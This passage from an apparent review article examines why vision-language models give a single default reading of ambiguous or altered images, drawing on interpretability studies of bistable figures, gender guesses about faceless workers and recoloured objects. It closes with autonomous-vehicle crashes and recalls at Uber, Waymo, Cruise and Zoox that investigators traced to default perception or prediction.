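Rotation and the red circle changed how many patches favoured each animal, and the model's final preference broadly followed. A hint in words, by contrast, acted mostly through processing on the text side, where information about the hint moved to the position of the next word in roughly layers 15 to 20. The researchers had expected the hint to change which parts of the picture the model drew on. They tested this with *activation patching*, replacing activations from one run with those from another to see whether the output changes. Replacing only the signals that control which image tokens the text draws on accounted for about 3% of the hint's effect.

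Patching also helped explain why the model left the second animal out of its answer. The researchers took single image tokens from the side-by-side pictures and put them into runs on the ambiguous drawings. A few of these tokens made the model more likely both to count two objects and to continue its answer with "and". These were mostly different from the tokens that produced "bird" or "rabbit". The model can therefore hold evidence for both animals and still name only one, partly because it represents the drawing as a single object.

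Counting is only part of the explanation, because some tokens in Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT 8B made "and" more likely while hardly affecting the count. The analysis also covers only small models of one family, but *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026), a separate study of a LLaVA model, likewise found signs of both interpretations inside the model for most bistable images.

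### AmbiBench

The 2024 benchmark had 29 images, too few for much comparison between kinds of ambiguity. Ma and colleagues released AmbiBench in 2026 with 2,238 images. *AmbiBench Metadata*, the description published with the data, lists nine categories, including bistable images, camouflaged objects, colour and geometric illusions, and pictures that contain several scenes. Some questions are open-ended, while others concern a marked region or ask where something is.

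For a bistable image, the reference answer can list both interpretations, such as "duck; rabbit", in which case "duck" alone is at best incomplete. The 2024 benchmark instead treated both labels as acceptable and measured how a model divided its preference between them.

Ma and colleagues also tried to improve a model without retraining it. They looked for attention heads (the separate components of each attention layer) involved in switching between interpretations, and amplified them. Agate reports that this raised the accuracy of InternVL3-2B, a small open model, from 29% to 42%.

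Nobody taught the model anything new, so it must already have contained some of the information it needed for the extra correct answers. But it still got more than half of the answers wrong. An overall accuracy score also can't show how much of the gain came from bistable images, or whether the amplified model would start to find second interpretations in ordinary pictures, which would make the method much less useful.

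### People whose gender cannot be seen

Outside psychology textbooks, an ambiguous picture is more often something like a photograph of a firefighter in full gear, seen from behind, who could be a man or a woman. Unlike the duck-rabbit, this picture has a correct answer if the person is real, though the picture doesn't reveal it. A model that always gives the same answer will therefore be wrong about some people.

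Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, used an image generator to make over 800 images of faceless or hidden figures in 15 occupations. A person checked each image and removed any with visible signs of gender. Four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then answered two kinds of question about the images.

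When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA-1.6 mentioned it more often and usually chose male, including for 80% of delivery drivers. The second question, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?", required a one-word answer. The table shows how often each model answered "female".

| Occupation | Women in the job (US) | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
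|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pilot | 7% | 37% | 42% | 12% | 12% |
| Florist | 66% | 15% | 17% | 12% | 18% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Nurse | 87% | 67% | 65% | 42% | 53% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 60% | 53% | 27% | 47% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 88% |

Someone who knew only the person's job and the American employment figures would guess "female" in the last six rows, but the models mostly guessed "male" for florists, cleaners and hairdressers. So their default isn't sensible in the way that guessing "four legs" for a blurry picture of a dog is, at least if the pictures represent American workers. However, the rows for pilots show that the models don't always exaggerate the share of men.

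The image generator may also have drawn figures whose build or posture suggested a man, despite the check. Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated the test with real photographs of construction workers and nurses and got similar answers. But they had only ten of each and didn't include florists or hairdressers, for whom the male default is most surprising.

### Comparing the answer with the signals inside

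Marin-Llobet and colleagues wanted to know whether the models' internal signals also leaned male. They used two lists of 21 words, one female (such as "mother" and "she") and one male ("father", "he"). At each layer, they converted every image token into the same space as the words and found the 20 entries closest to it. The score is:

token score = (female entries − male entries) ÷ 20

If 14 of the closest entries are female and 6 are male, the score is 0.4. A score of 1 means all the entries are female, and −1 means all are male. The score for a whole image is the average over the 5% of tokens with the strongest scores in either direction.

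The method responds to visible people as it should. Adding a man to an empty kitchen produced male scores where he stood, and adding a woman produced female ones. Pictures without people scored almost exactly zero on average.

The scores leaned male from the early layers to the last for firefighters and construction workers, and female throughout for nurses and makeup artists. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle of the network but fell sharply towards the end, and the models' overall answer was "male". The researchers never found the opposite combination, a male lean inside the network and a mostly female answer.

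A female score for a florist more likely reflects associations with flowers, aprons and colours than detection of a woman in the picture. In one experiment, changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female score. The model therefore seems to have two competing stereotypes, one about florists and one about people in general, and its answer usually follows the general one. In one case, Qwen2-VL generated a written explanation that flower shops are typically associated with women but the job isn't gender-specific, and its guess was male.

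The gender signal in the middle layers of Qwen2-VL influences the model's answers. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender-related component from the image tokens at a middle layer, "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. There were only 20 images per occupation, so these are drops of seven and four answers. Adding a female component turned "male" answers into "female" ones, but a random change of the same size didn't.

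It's less certain that the late drop in the scores causes the male default. This kind of model generates its answer from the text positions, which take in information from the image tokens at earlier layers. Nothing uses the image tokens after the last layer, so a drop there can't change the answer. A drop at an earlier layer could, but the researchers consider the exact mechanism an open question.

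Two tests narrowed down the origin of the late drop. A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training showed a milder form of it, so the training that teaches models to follow instructions and give careful answers didn't create it. When the model received only the names of occupations, without a picture, the female lean of "nurse" and "florist" grew stronger in the late layers. This contrasts with the 2024 results on bistable images, where swapping the language model could reverse a preference. Similar defaults in a model's answers can evidently come from different parts of the system.

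### Is it a fault to give only one interpretation?

People also report one animal at a time, so a model that answers "duck" may not be wrong. The drawing contains one head, and "a duck and a rabbit" would describe a picture of two animals. The counting experiments suggest that models leave out the second animal partly for this reason.

The models also rarely answered "a duck or a rabbit", though that would be accurate. Takatsuki and colleagues counted every continuation that named more than one animal, whichever word joined the names.

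The comparison with people has limits too. People can't see both animals at once, but after their perception has switched, they can report that the drawing shows either. The models in these studies encode the picture once and answer. Rewording the question or sampling randomly can lead a model to name the other animal, but Takatsuki and colleagues point out that this isn't the same as switching during continued viewing.

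If 70 people describe Rubin's vase, some will mention a vase and others faces, and anyone who compares their answers will learn that the picture is ambiguous. If those 70 people instead ask a model that always writes its most probable answer, they will all get the same description, and comparing the answers won't reveal the ambiguity.

At the angle where the duck and the rabbit are equally probable, a model can't justify leaving one out on the grounds that it is probably wrong, as it could with the alternative reading of a five-legged dog in a blurry picture. Leaving out a reading matters little to someone who wants a short caption for a drawing, but it could matter a great deal to someone searching camera footage for a missing woman if the system has recorded every figure in a heavy coat as a man.

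The form of the question also affects the answer. A model that must answer "male" or "female" in one word has to choose, though its developers can reasonably worry that it so often guesses the same one. Standard tests encourage single answers too. Chen, Zou and colleagues note in *Looking Beyond the One* that systems for answering questions about pictures typically assume one interpretation, and researchers typically score them against one, even if the question could refer to several objects.

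A model can sometimes avoid choosing between interpretations, without listing them, by giving a description that fits them all. For example, "a person arranging flowers" is true whether the florist is a man or a woman, and most of the models gave answers like that when the question allowed it. This works less well for the duck-rabbit, because "an animal's head" leaves out what most people would want to know.

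## Is the other interpretation never seen, or seen and overruled?

A model that answers "yellow" for a picture of a blue banana may have failed to detect the blue, or it may have detected the blue and answered "yellow" anyway because bananas are usually yellow. A better vision encoder could help in the first case but not in the second.

A model can output the same word whether it never represents the other interpretation or represents it and then overrules it, so researchers look for the difference in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The studies of duck-rabbits and of faceless florists found traces in the activations of an answer that the model didn't output, though how much such traces prove depends on the method.

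### Four ways to look inside a model

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability of five legs = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. If the probe is right about new pictures, the activations contain information about the number of legs. But if every five-legged dog in the examples came from an image editor and every four-legged one from a camera, the probe could learn to detect signs of editing instead of the number of legs.

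The *logit lens* needs no training. A language model's final step turns the activations of its last layer into a logit for every token it could write. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. Researchers can compare the logits for "blue" and "yellow" from layer to layer. These estimates can be distorted, because the final step was trained to read only the last layer.

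The result also depends on which spellings count. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, looked for six written forms of each answer, such as "blue", "Blue" and "BLUE". In the model BLIP-2, looking for all six moved the correct colour's average rank among all tokens from 170th to about third.

Takatsuki and colleagues used activation patching on the duck-rabbit, swapping activations between runs. Unlike a probe or the logit lens, activation patching tests cause and effect.

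A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original activations from that list:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

rebuilt h = W₂z + b₂

Each entry of z is a *feature*, and many features respond to something people can name, such as rabbits. Researchers usually name a feature after the pictures that activate it most. They can also push the answer in some direction by adding a feature's pattern to the activations during a run, which is a form of *steering*.

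| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The activations contain the information | Whether the model uses it |
| Logit lens | One answer outscores another at that layer | Whether later layers treat the activations the same way |
| Activation patching | The replaced activations affect the answer | Which of the differences between the two runs mattered |
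| Sparse autoencoder | A recognisable pattern is active | Whether the pattern means what its name suggests |

Negative results are harder to interpret. A probe can fail because the information is present in a form too complicated for it to detect, and steering can fail because the researchers chose the wrong direction.

### Ten models and a blue banana

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues applied all four methods to the banana question. They gave ten open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, 493 pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour. They counted a picture as a success if the model gave the pictured colour a higher logit than the usual colour at the last layer. They also used pictures with reversed sizes, but those results are less reliable because changing "bigger" to "smaller" in the question brought the models' consistency close to chance.

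The models usually favoured the pictured colour over the usual one, from 58% of cases for the weakest model, InternVL2-8B, to 96% for the two strongest. Under the logit lens, the pictured colour typically began to score higher than the usual colour between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model.

The researchers then checked whether the failures began with a weaker signal from the picture. They ran each model on the blue banana and on an ordinary yellow one, and measured the distance between the two sets of activations before the point where blue normally overtakes yellow. If a model fails because it didn't register the blue, the two sets should be closer together when it fails than when it succeeds.

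The average distance was not generally larger in successes than in failures. Across the ten models, the average in successes was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average in failures. The difference was not statistically significant in six models, and in three of the other four the distance was larger in failures.

Linear probes gave a similar result, reaching an AUC of at least 0.86 a tenth of the way through each network. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random picture with the attribute higher than a random picture without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes' average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between successes and failures.

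This is fairly good evidence that the failures don't come from a weaker signal. It is less certain that the signal represents "blue", because the distance reflects any difference between the two pictures. The activations could encode that a banana looks odd without encoding which colour it is. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific labels would better test whether the activations encode the colour itself or something correlated with it.

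Across the study's seven smaller models, success rate had a correlation of only 0.198 with the strength of the encoding, but 0.847 with the gap between the two colours' final logits. This contrast is less informative than it looks because a success is by definition a case where the final gap favours the pictured colour, so models with a larger average gap will nearly always have more successes. The encoding distances are also hard to compare between models because each has its own internal scale. The average distance was 3.8 in LLaVA-Next and 178.6 in DeepSeek-Janus. Comparing successes with failures within one model avoids both problems.

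The scoring method may also affect the results. InternVL2-8B succeeded on 58% of the pictures by the logit measure, but its accuracy before any intervention was 83.6% in a later experiment on 293 of the same pictures.

### What moving a yellow banana into the model proves

In their patching experiment, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues saved a model's activations for the yellow banana at one layer and inserted them while the model processed the blue banana. They tested nine models with 100 pictures each. When they replaced the activations of every token, 60% to 84% of the outputs changed from the pictured colour to the usual one. When they replaced only those of the last token, where researchers usually patch text-only models, at most 1% changed. Replacing only the image tokens' activations produced most or all of the full effect, while replacing only the text tokens' activations produced almost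 none.

The answer therefore depends on colour information that is still spread across the image tokens at that layer. But the experiment doesn't show that an expectation overruled anything. The inserted activations came from a picture of a yellow banana, so "yellow" was both the usual colour and the colour in that picture. A model with no expectations about bananas should also have changed its answer. In most of the patched runs, the model had answered correctly before patching, so these runs are little help in explaining its wrong answers.

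Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also steered three models by adding the average difference between altered and ordinary pictures to their activations, either directly or through a sparse autoencoder. Steering at the best layers, which were early, raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. At the layer where blue overtakes yellow in InternVL2-8B, the gain was at most 0.3 points. They take this to mean that an intervention must come before the competition between the answers develops. But the early gains could equally mean that a stronger signal from the picture helps, which would fit less well with their claim that models already see well enough.

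### Pictures that override knowledge

The banana pictures come from the Visual CounterFact collection. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025), which introduced it, tested three models and drew attention to the opposite error, in which a model gives the pictured colour when asked about the usual one. The models were right 82% to 84% of the time on questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" about a blue strawberry. When asked what colour *most* strawberries are, they were right 84% to 87% of the time with an ordinary picture but only 38% to 47% with an altered one, often giving the pictured colour instead.

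The logit lens suggests that the two answers compete until late in the network. When the question was about most strawberries, the usual colour tended to gain in the middle and late layers before the pictured colour overtook it. The higher-scoring answer changed at least once on 58% of the colour pictures in LLaVA-Next, compared with 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro.

Golovanevsky and colleagues also averaged the difference between a model's activations for "this" questions and for "most" questions, and added the result to the last token's activations in four successive layers. This changed 90% to 94% of the targeted colour answers from the usual colour to the pictured one. The added pattern is an average over hundreds of objects, so it can't contain the colour of any particular strawberry. When the answer for a blue strawberry changes to blue, that colour must have come from the model's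 own activations for the picture. A model can therefore represent the pictured colour while answering with the usual one, which is stronger evidence of overruling than the patched banana. However, most of the models' mistakes on "this" questions were disagreements over similar shades, such as gold and orange, so the study contained few clear cases of a model defaulting when asked about the pictured object.

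This worked at the last token, where Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that their own interventions had almost no effect. That may be because they added a pattern that comes from changing the picture, which has to replace information held in hundreds of image tokens. The pattern used here comes from changing the question and can act like a new instruction. In LLaVA-Next, it increased attention to the image much more than rewording the question did.

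### Attention heads that favour the picture

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traced the competition between the image and the model's stored knowledge to a small number of attention heads. The study used pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, each paired with an unfinished sentence ("The wolf is howling at the"). Adding the picture lowered the probability LLaVA-NeXT gave to "moon" from 78% to 17% and raised the probability of "sun" to 26%.

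The researchers used the logit lens to pick the 20 attention heads that most favoured the pictured word and the 20 that most favoured the usual one. In LLaVA-NeXT, the picture-favouring heads directed about 60% of their attention to image tokens, twice as much as the others. Both groups were concentrated in the last layers.

To test whether these heads affect the answer, Ortu and colleagues reduced the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image and increased the other group's attention to the text. The share of pictures for which LLaVA-NeXT preferred the usual word rose from 27% to 74%. The same change to 100 random heads made little difference. Reducing the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image left accuracy unchanged on a standard test of which objects a picture contains, so the model doesn't need these heads for vision in general.

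In the reverse intervention, the researchers strengthened the picture-favouring heads and weakened the others, and preferences for the usual word fell from 27% to 16%. Drawing more on the picture thus removed, on balance, about four in ten of the model's defaults. In those cases, the evidence for the other interpretation was available but had been overruled. In the rest, the evidence could have been missing, or the intervention could have been too weak to make the model use it.

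### Legs are harder than colours

Results for colour may not carry over to counting, because a banana's colour covers the whole banana, while an extra leg may occupy only a few image tokens. Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell four legs from five. It was right 95.26% of the time, while LLaVA-OneVision's own answers were no better than chance. Much of the information the encoder passes on about legs apparently never affects the answer.

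The comparison favours the probe, however, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of this one distinction, whereas the language model has to use the same encoder output to answer every question.

Alzahrani and colleagues instead measured attention in pictures with an unusual number of parts, from the last token, which produces the answer, to the image tokens that cover those parts. This attention was 35.2% higher in Qwen3-VL-8B when the model answered correctly than when it didn't, and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B. This alone doesn't prove that low attention causes the errors, because a clearly drawn leg might both attract attention and be easier to count.

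They therefore directly boosted attention to the counted parts. Adding the logarithm of 3 to a token's attention score triples its weight before the head rescales its weights to add up to one. A token with 2% of a head's attention would then get about 5.8%. Across 14 open models, boosts of this kind raised average accuracy on the altered pictures by 3.3 percentage points and reduced canonical answers by 4.0 points.

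These gains come from the best of 12 settings for each model, so Alzahrani and colleagues treat them as an upper bound for the settings they tried. The boost uses hand-drawn boxes to show the model where to look, so their argument that it adds no information holds only for the number of legs. Even with that help, the models recovered only a small part of the 42 points they lose when the pictures become unusual. The models evidently had some of the evidence and underused it, but the experiment can't establish that this was true of most of the evidence.

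### Both readings of one drawing

Agate studied the same competition in bistable images by giving 83 of them to a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 model and collecting 40 captions for each, using neutral prompts such as "What is in this image?". For ten images, the captions almost never named either reading. The model described the Necker cube, a wireframe that can appear to face up or down, as "a wireframe drawing of a cube". Agate then asked the model about those ten images again, naming both readings in the question.

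| Regime | Images | Neutral prompt | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-dominant | 38 | Mostly names one reading | Not asked |
| Force-dominant | 7 | Names neither | Picks the same reading at least 70% of the time |
| Force-balanced | 3 | Names neither | Splits about evenly |

The other 35 images fell in between. LLaVA's vision encoder receives the picture but not the question, so its output was identical under both prompts. Whatever made the model commit to a reading on all ten images must have happened in the language model. But a model forced to choose may guess, so answering "old woman" doesn't prove that it had detected one.

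To see what the encoder had passed on, Agate trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the encoder layer that LLaVA uses. For each reading, Agate chose the 15 features that best separated unambiguous pictures of it from unambiguous pictures of the other reading, such as ducks from rabbits. Both sets of features counted as active in 50 of 69 bistable images, including all 12 duck-rabbits and 13 of 14 Necker cubes, but only 7 of 16 images that combine faces and a vase.

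Rabbit features counted as "active" if they were more active than their median for pictures of ducks, which is a low threshold. Half of all ordinary duck pictures would pass by definition, so plain ducks would appear to contain both animals about half the time. The observed rate of 72% (50 of 69) is modestly above that baseline. The duck-rabbits and Necker cubes are clearly above it, but the faces and vases are not. The comparison pictures also showed ducks and rabbits in ponds and fields, so a difference in style could have shifted the results either way.

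Agate then steered the encoder's output towards one reading in images where both sets were active:

- For duck-rabbits, the strongest push towards the rabbit produced rabbit captions for 4 of 12 images, compared with 2 of 12 for the weakest push.
- For landscapes that conceal a face, pushing towards the face raised its share of captions from 30% to 60% of ten images. Pushing towards the landscape never got beyond its original 50%.
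- For seven drawings that can be a young or an old woman, no push in either direction produced a caption that chose between them, although descriptions of hair and hats changed.

Agate concludes that the model settles on a reading after the vision encoder. The change of prompt supports this well. The failed steering is weaker support, because the features may not have captured what the language model uses to tell young from old, and Agate did not compare them with random features. For some duck-rabbits, changing the encoder's output did change the caption, so that output still has some influence on the reading.

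Agate's account of the failures also has a gap. It treats the drawings of the woman as the evenly balanced case, but the ones in the forced-choice test had mostly produced lopsided answers. The evenly split answers came from the Necker cubes, which Agate did not steer.

### Outweighed rather than ignored

Evidence can affect an answer and still lose. Barua and colleagues, whose experiments set a passage of text against an image, express this in one equation:

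s = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π

Here s is the log odds of the text's answer against the image's, e_T is the evidence from the text, e_V is the evidence from the image, and π is the model's preference when it has neither. Positive numbers favour the text's answer. The weights β_T and β_V indicate how much of each source's evidence counts, with 1 meaning all of it.

One example comes from Qwen3.5-4B's averages on photographs of real-world scenes. A typical question is about the colour of a traffic light that is green in the photograph but red in the passage.

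| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | +4.768 | 0.477 | +2.27 |
| Image | −1.653 | 0.707 | −1.17 |
| Prior | −0.102 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Total | | | +1.00 |

A total of 1.00 corresponds to a probability of about 73% for the text's answer, compared with about 95% if both sources had full weight. The model gives the image more weight than the text, but the text's answer is still more probable because the image's evidence is weaker to begin with. Someone who saw only the final answers might wrongly conclude that the model gives more weight to text.

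This additive rule predicted the models' preferences much better than a rule that uses only the more confident source, so the losing source usually still has some influence. The weights also seem stable. Barua and colleagues fitted them on blurred images and scrambled passages, and the same weights worked about as well on images with blacked-out pixels and passages with vaguer wording.

The equation has not yet been tested on images like one of a five-legged dog, where the expectation of four legs would belong in π. The existing results don't suggest that models generally give that term too much weight. When the researchers let the weight vary, it stayed close to 1 in three of the four models and fell to between 0.53 and 0.66 in Qwen3.5-4B. But few of their questions have an answer as predictable as the number of legs on a dog. Barua and colleagues propose counterfactual images as the next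 test.

### Evidence that never gets through

Other research suggests that information is lost at an earlier stage. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues searched for pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically despite visible differences, such as which way an animal is facing. Vision-language models often gave wrong answers about those differences. In a more recent example, spreading the five-legged wolf's legs over more image tokens was enough to correct the count.

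However, CLIP's similarity score compares a single summary of each picture, while models such as LLaVA receive hundreds of separate image tokens. A difference missing from the summary may still be present in the tokens. Something like this happened with the handwritten notes, where a larger language model could name objects that the encoder's own caption matching got wrong.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, tested perception with simple questions. In their main example, a caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. They took captions that a model completed incorrectly without the picture, then compared cases where the model kept its wrong word after receiving the picture with cases where it corrected itself.

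| Correct answers from four models | Kept the wrong word | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Is soccer being played? | 64–93% | 78–99% |
| Are the women playing soccer? | 74–89% | 89–98% |
| Are the women playing volleyball? | 16–30% | 53–61% |

Even when the models kept the wrong word, they could usually confirm that the right activity was in the picture, so the evidence wasn't simply missing. But they usually accepted the false statement too. This may partly reflect the familiar tendency to say "yes", since "no" is the correct answer only in the last row.

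When a model answered all of these visual questions correctly, it also completed the caption correctly about 90% to 98% of the time. Clear cases of a model reading the picture properly and then giving its default were therefore uncommon in this test. Fang and colleagues did find some, in which a small rewording of the caption changed the final word without changing any of the answers about the picture.

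The weakest internal signals come from medicine. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, paired chest X-rays with reports and asked four models whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. No model answered that the image contradicted the report on any mismatched pair. Probes could barely distinguish mismatched from matched pairs, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.65. These figures may be too high, because the researchers have not yet checked how well a probe does with the text alone.

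Eldagla and colleagues then tested whether InternVL2-8B detects contradictions that don't appear in its answers. Steering along the difference between matched and mismatched pairs never produced a contradiction answer, though "inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9%. Removing the "inconclusive" option produced contradiction answers for at most 3.0% of mismatched pairs, against 1.3% of matched ones. They conclude that the models are uncertain, rather than detecting contradictions that their answers leave out.

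"Uncertain" may be too generous a description, since Qwen2-VL answered that the image supported the report for at least 99% of mismatched pairs, and the study did not test whether the models can read X-rays at all. The two studies' opposite conclusions are unsurprising, because a blue banana differs from a yellow one over a large part of the picture, while an X-ray can contradict a report in one faint detail.

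### Encoded but unused

Evidence can also be present but never weighed against the default. A probe may find the fifth leg in a pattern of activations that the language model never learned to use. Giving visual evidence more weight would not help in that case, because the model would first have to learn to use that pattern.

Removing information and measuring how the answer changes gives better evidence that a model uses it. When Takatsuki and colleagues set the duck's patches to zero, the probability of "duck" fell almost to zero. To sort the failures in the banana study, researchers could similarly take a blue banana that a model calls yellow, replace its image tokens with those of a yellow banana, and measure the probability of "yellow" before and after. If the probability rises, the blue had made "yellow" less likely, but not enough to change the answer. If it stays the same, the blue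 had no effect on the answer, even if a probe could find it. Counting how many answers flip, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did, can't separate these cases, because the answer is "yellow" before and after the swap.

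## Which failures in use have been traced to a default interpretation, and how are they recorded?

Researchers can rerun a model on the same blue banana, changing its activations each time, but crash investigators depend largely on what the vehicle recorded. One unusually detailed record comes from Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving test car killed a woman on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

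The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, used data from Uber to reconstruct the system's last few seconds before the collision.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

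The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a typical goal for its label. For example, the usual goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane.

Three of the system's rules mattered in Tempe:

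- When an object's label changed, the system stopped using its tracking history.
- An object labelled "other" had no goal. The system treated it as stationary, and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no set goal either. The system could still predict a crossing from the person's speed, but only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian.

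It never labelled the woman a pedestrian at all.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
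| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its way |

The woman was crossing from the car's left throughout. When the system kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. When the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her moving across the road. The first "bicycle" label came 2.6 seconds after the first lidar detection. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person covers about 3.6 metres in that time, roughly the width of a lane.

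Unlike the ImageNet classifiers, Uber's system had a label for unknown objects, but this didn't help, because the next stage treated them as stationary.

At least some of these defaults came from Uber's design rather than from training data. They also weren't justified by rarity, because Uber's test operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained the operators to expect it.

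The NTSB attributes both the wrong labels and the wrong paths to the system's lack of provision for such pedestrians. That explains the paths better than the labels, since a rule about where pedestrians walk shouldn't stop a system from recognising a pedestrian. The bicycle may have contributed to the wrong labels.

The sensors seem to have worked. The system reported no faults, and both radar and lidar detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, although she becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before it.

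Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the system first changed the label to "bicycle". It could have stopped in about 42 metres by braking within the limits Uber had set. By the time the system predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. The system then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

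A better prediction was one of several things that could have prevented the death. The NTSB named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while she looked down at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

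After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. In a simulation by Uber, the newer software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because the software had changed in several ways, the simulation can't show how much keeping the tracking history would have helped on its own.

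### Wrong predictions about trucks, buses and cars

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car came up behind it in that lane and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, adds that the wheels at the trailing end of the pickup were turned to one side, so the pickup kept travelling at an angle instead of lining up behind the tow truck.

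Waymo does not state in either document what motion the software predicted. The software may have treated the pickup as an ordinary vehicle that would drive off in the direction it faced. In that case, the first error was in perception, because the software hadn't recognised that the pickup was being towed. Or it may have recognised the tow and predicted that the pickup would swing into line, as towed vehicles normally do, which would be an error of prediction only. Either way, the mistake would be a default, but engineers would have to fix different parts of the system.

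A default matters more in a fleet than in one driver, as the second collision shows. All 444 driving systems covered by the recall had the same fault, so any of them could have made the same mistake with that pickup. Waymo had updated them all by 12 January 2024.

Cruise's earlier *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) is clearer about the assumption behind a crash. A driverless car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car's software had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software predicted that the front section was still moving forward and would take the rear section with it. Although the rear section was in view as the bus slowed down, the software gave more weight to this prediction, so the car braked too late.

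A prediction of movement can also be wrong because the other vehicle stops. In Las Vegas in April 2025, a car was edging out of a driveway as a driverless Zoox taxi approached. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the taxi's software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car would pull into its lane. The taxi could then plan a path based on that prediction and be unable to avoid a collision if the car stopped instead. "Inaccurately confident" suggests that the software gave too little weight to the possibility that the car would stop, but Zoox doesn't report how confident the prediction was.

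### Misread scenes in recent recalls

A recall from July 2026 involves something closer to a perception error. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs on six occasions and drove past them into freeway construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to the software giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

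That "and/or" covers two different faults. In one, the car fails to recognise a construction zone and may treat it as open freeway, which is a default interpretation. In the other, the car recognises the zone but enters it to avoid something else, making a bad decision despite perceiving the scene correctly. Waymo changed the software to address both.

In another recall, the car detected the hazard but didn't respond strongly enough. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway.

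Sometimes a system misses the hazard itself. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns a driverless taxi that entered the scene of a fire in June 2026 because heavy smoke obscured the scene. Zoox reports that the software might not detect such smoke, but doesn't say whether the sensors failed to register it or the software failed to interpret the sensor data.

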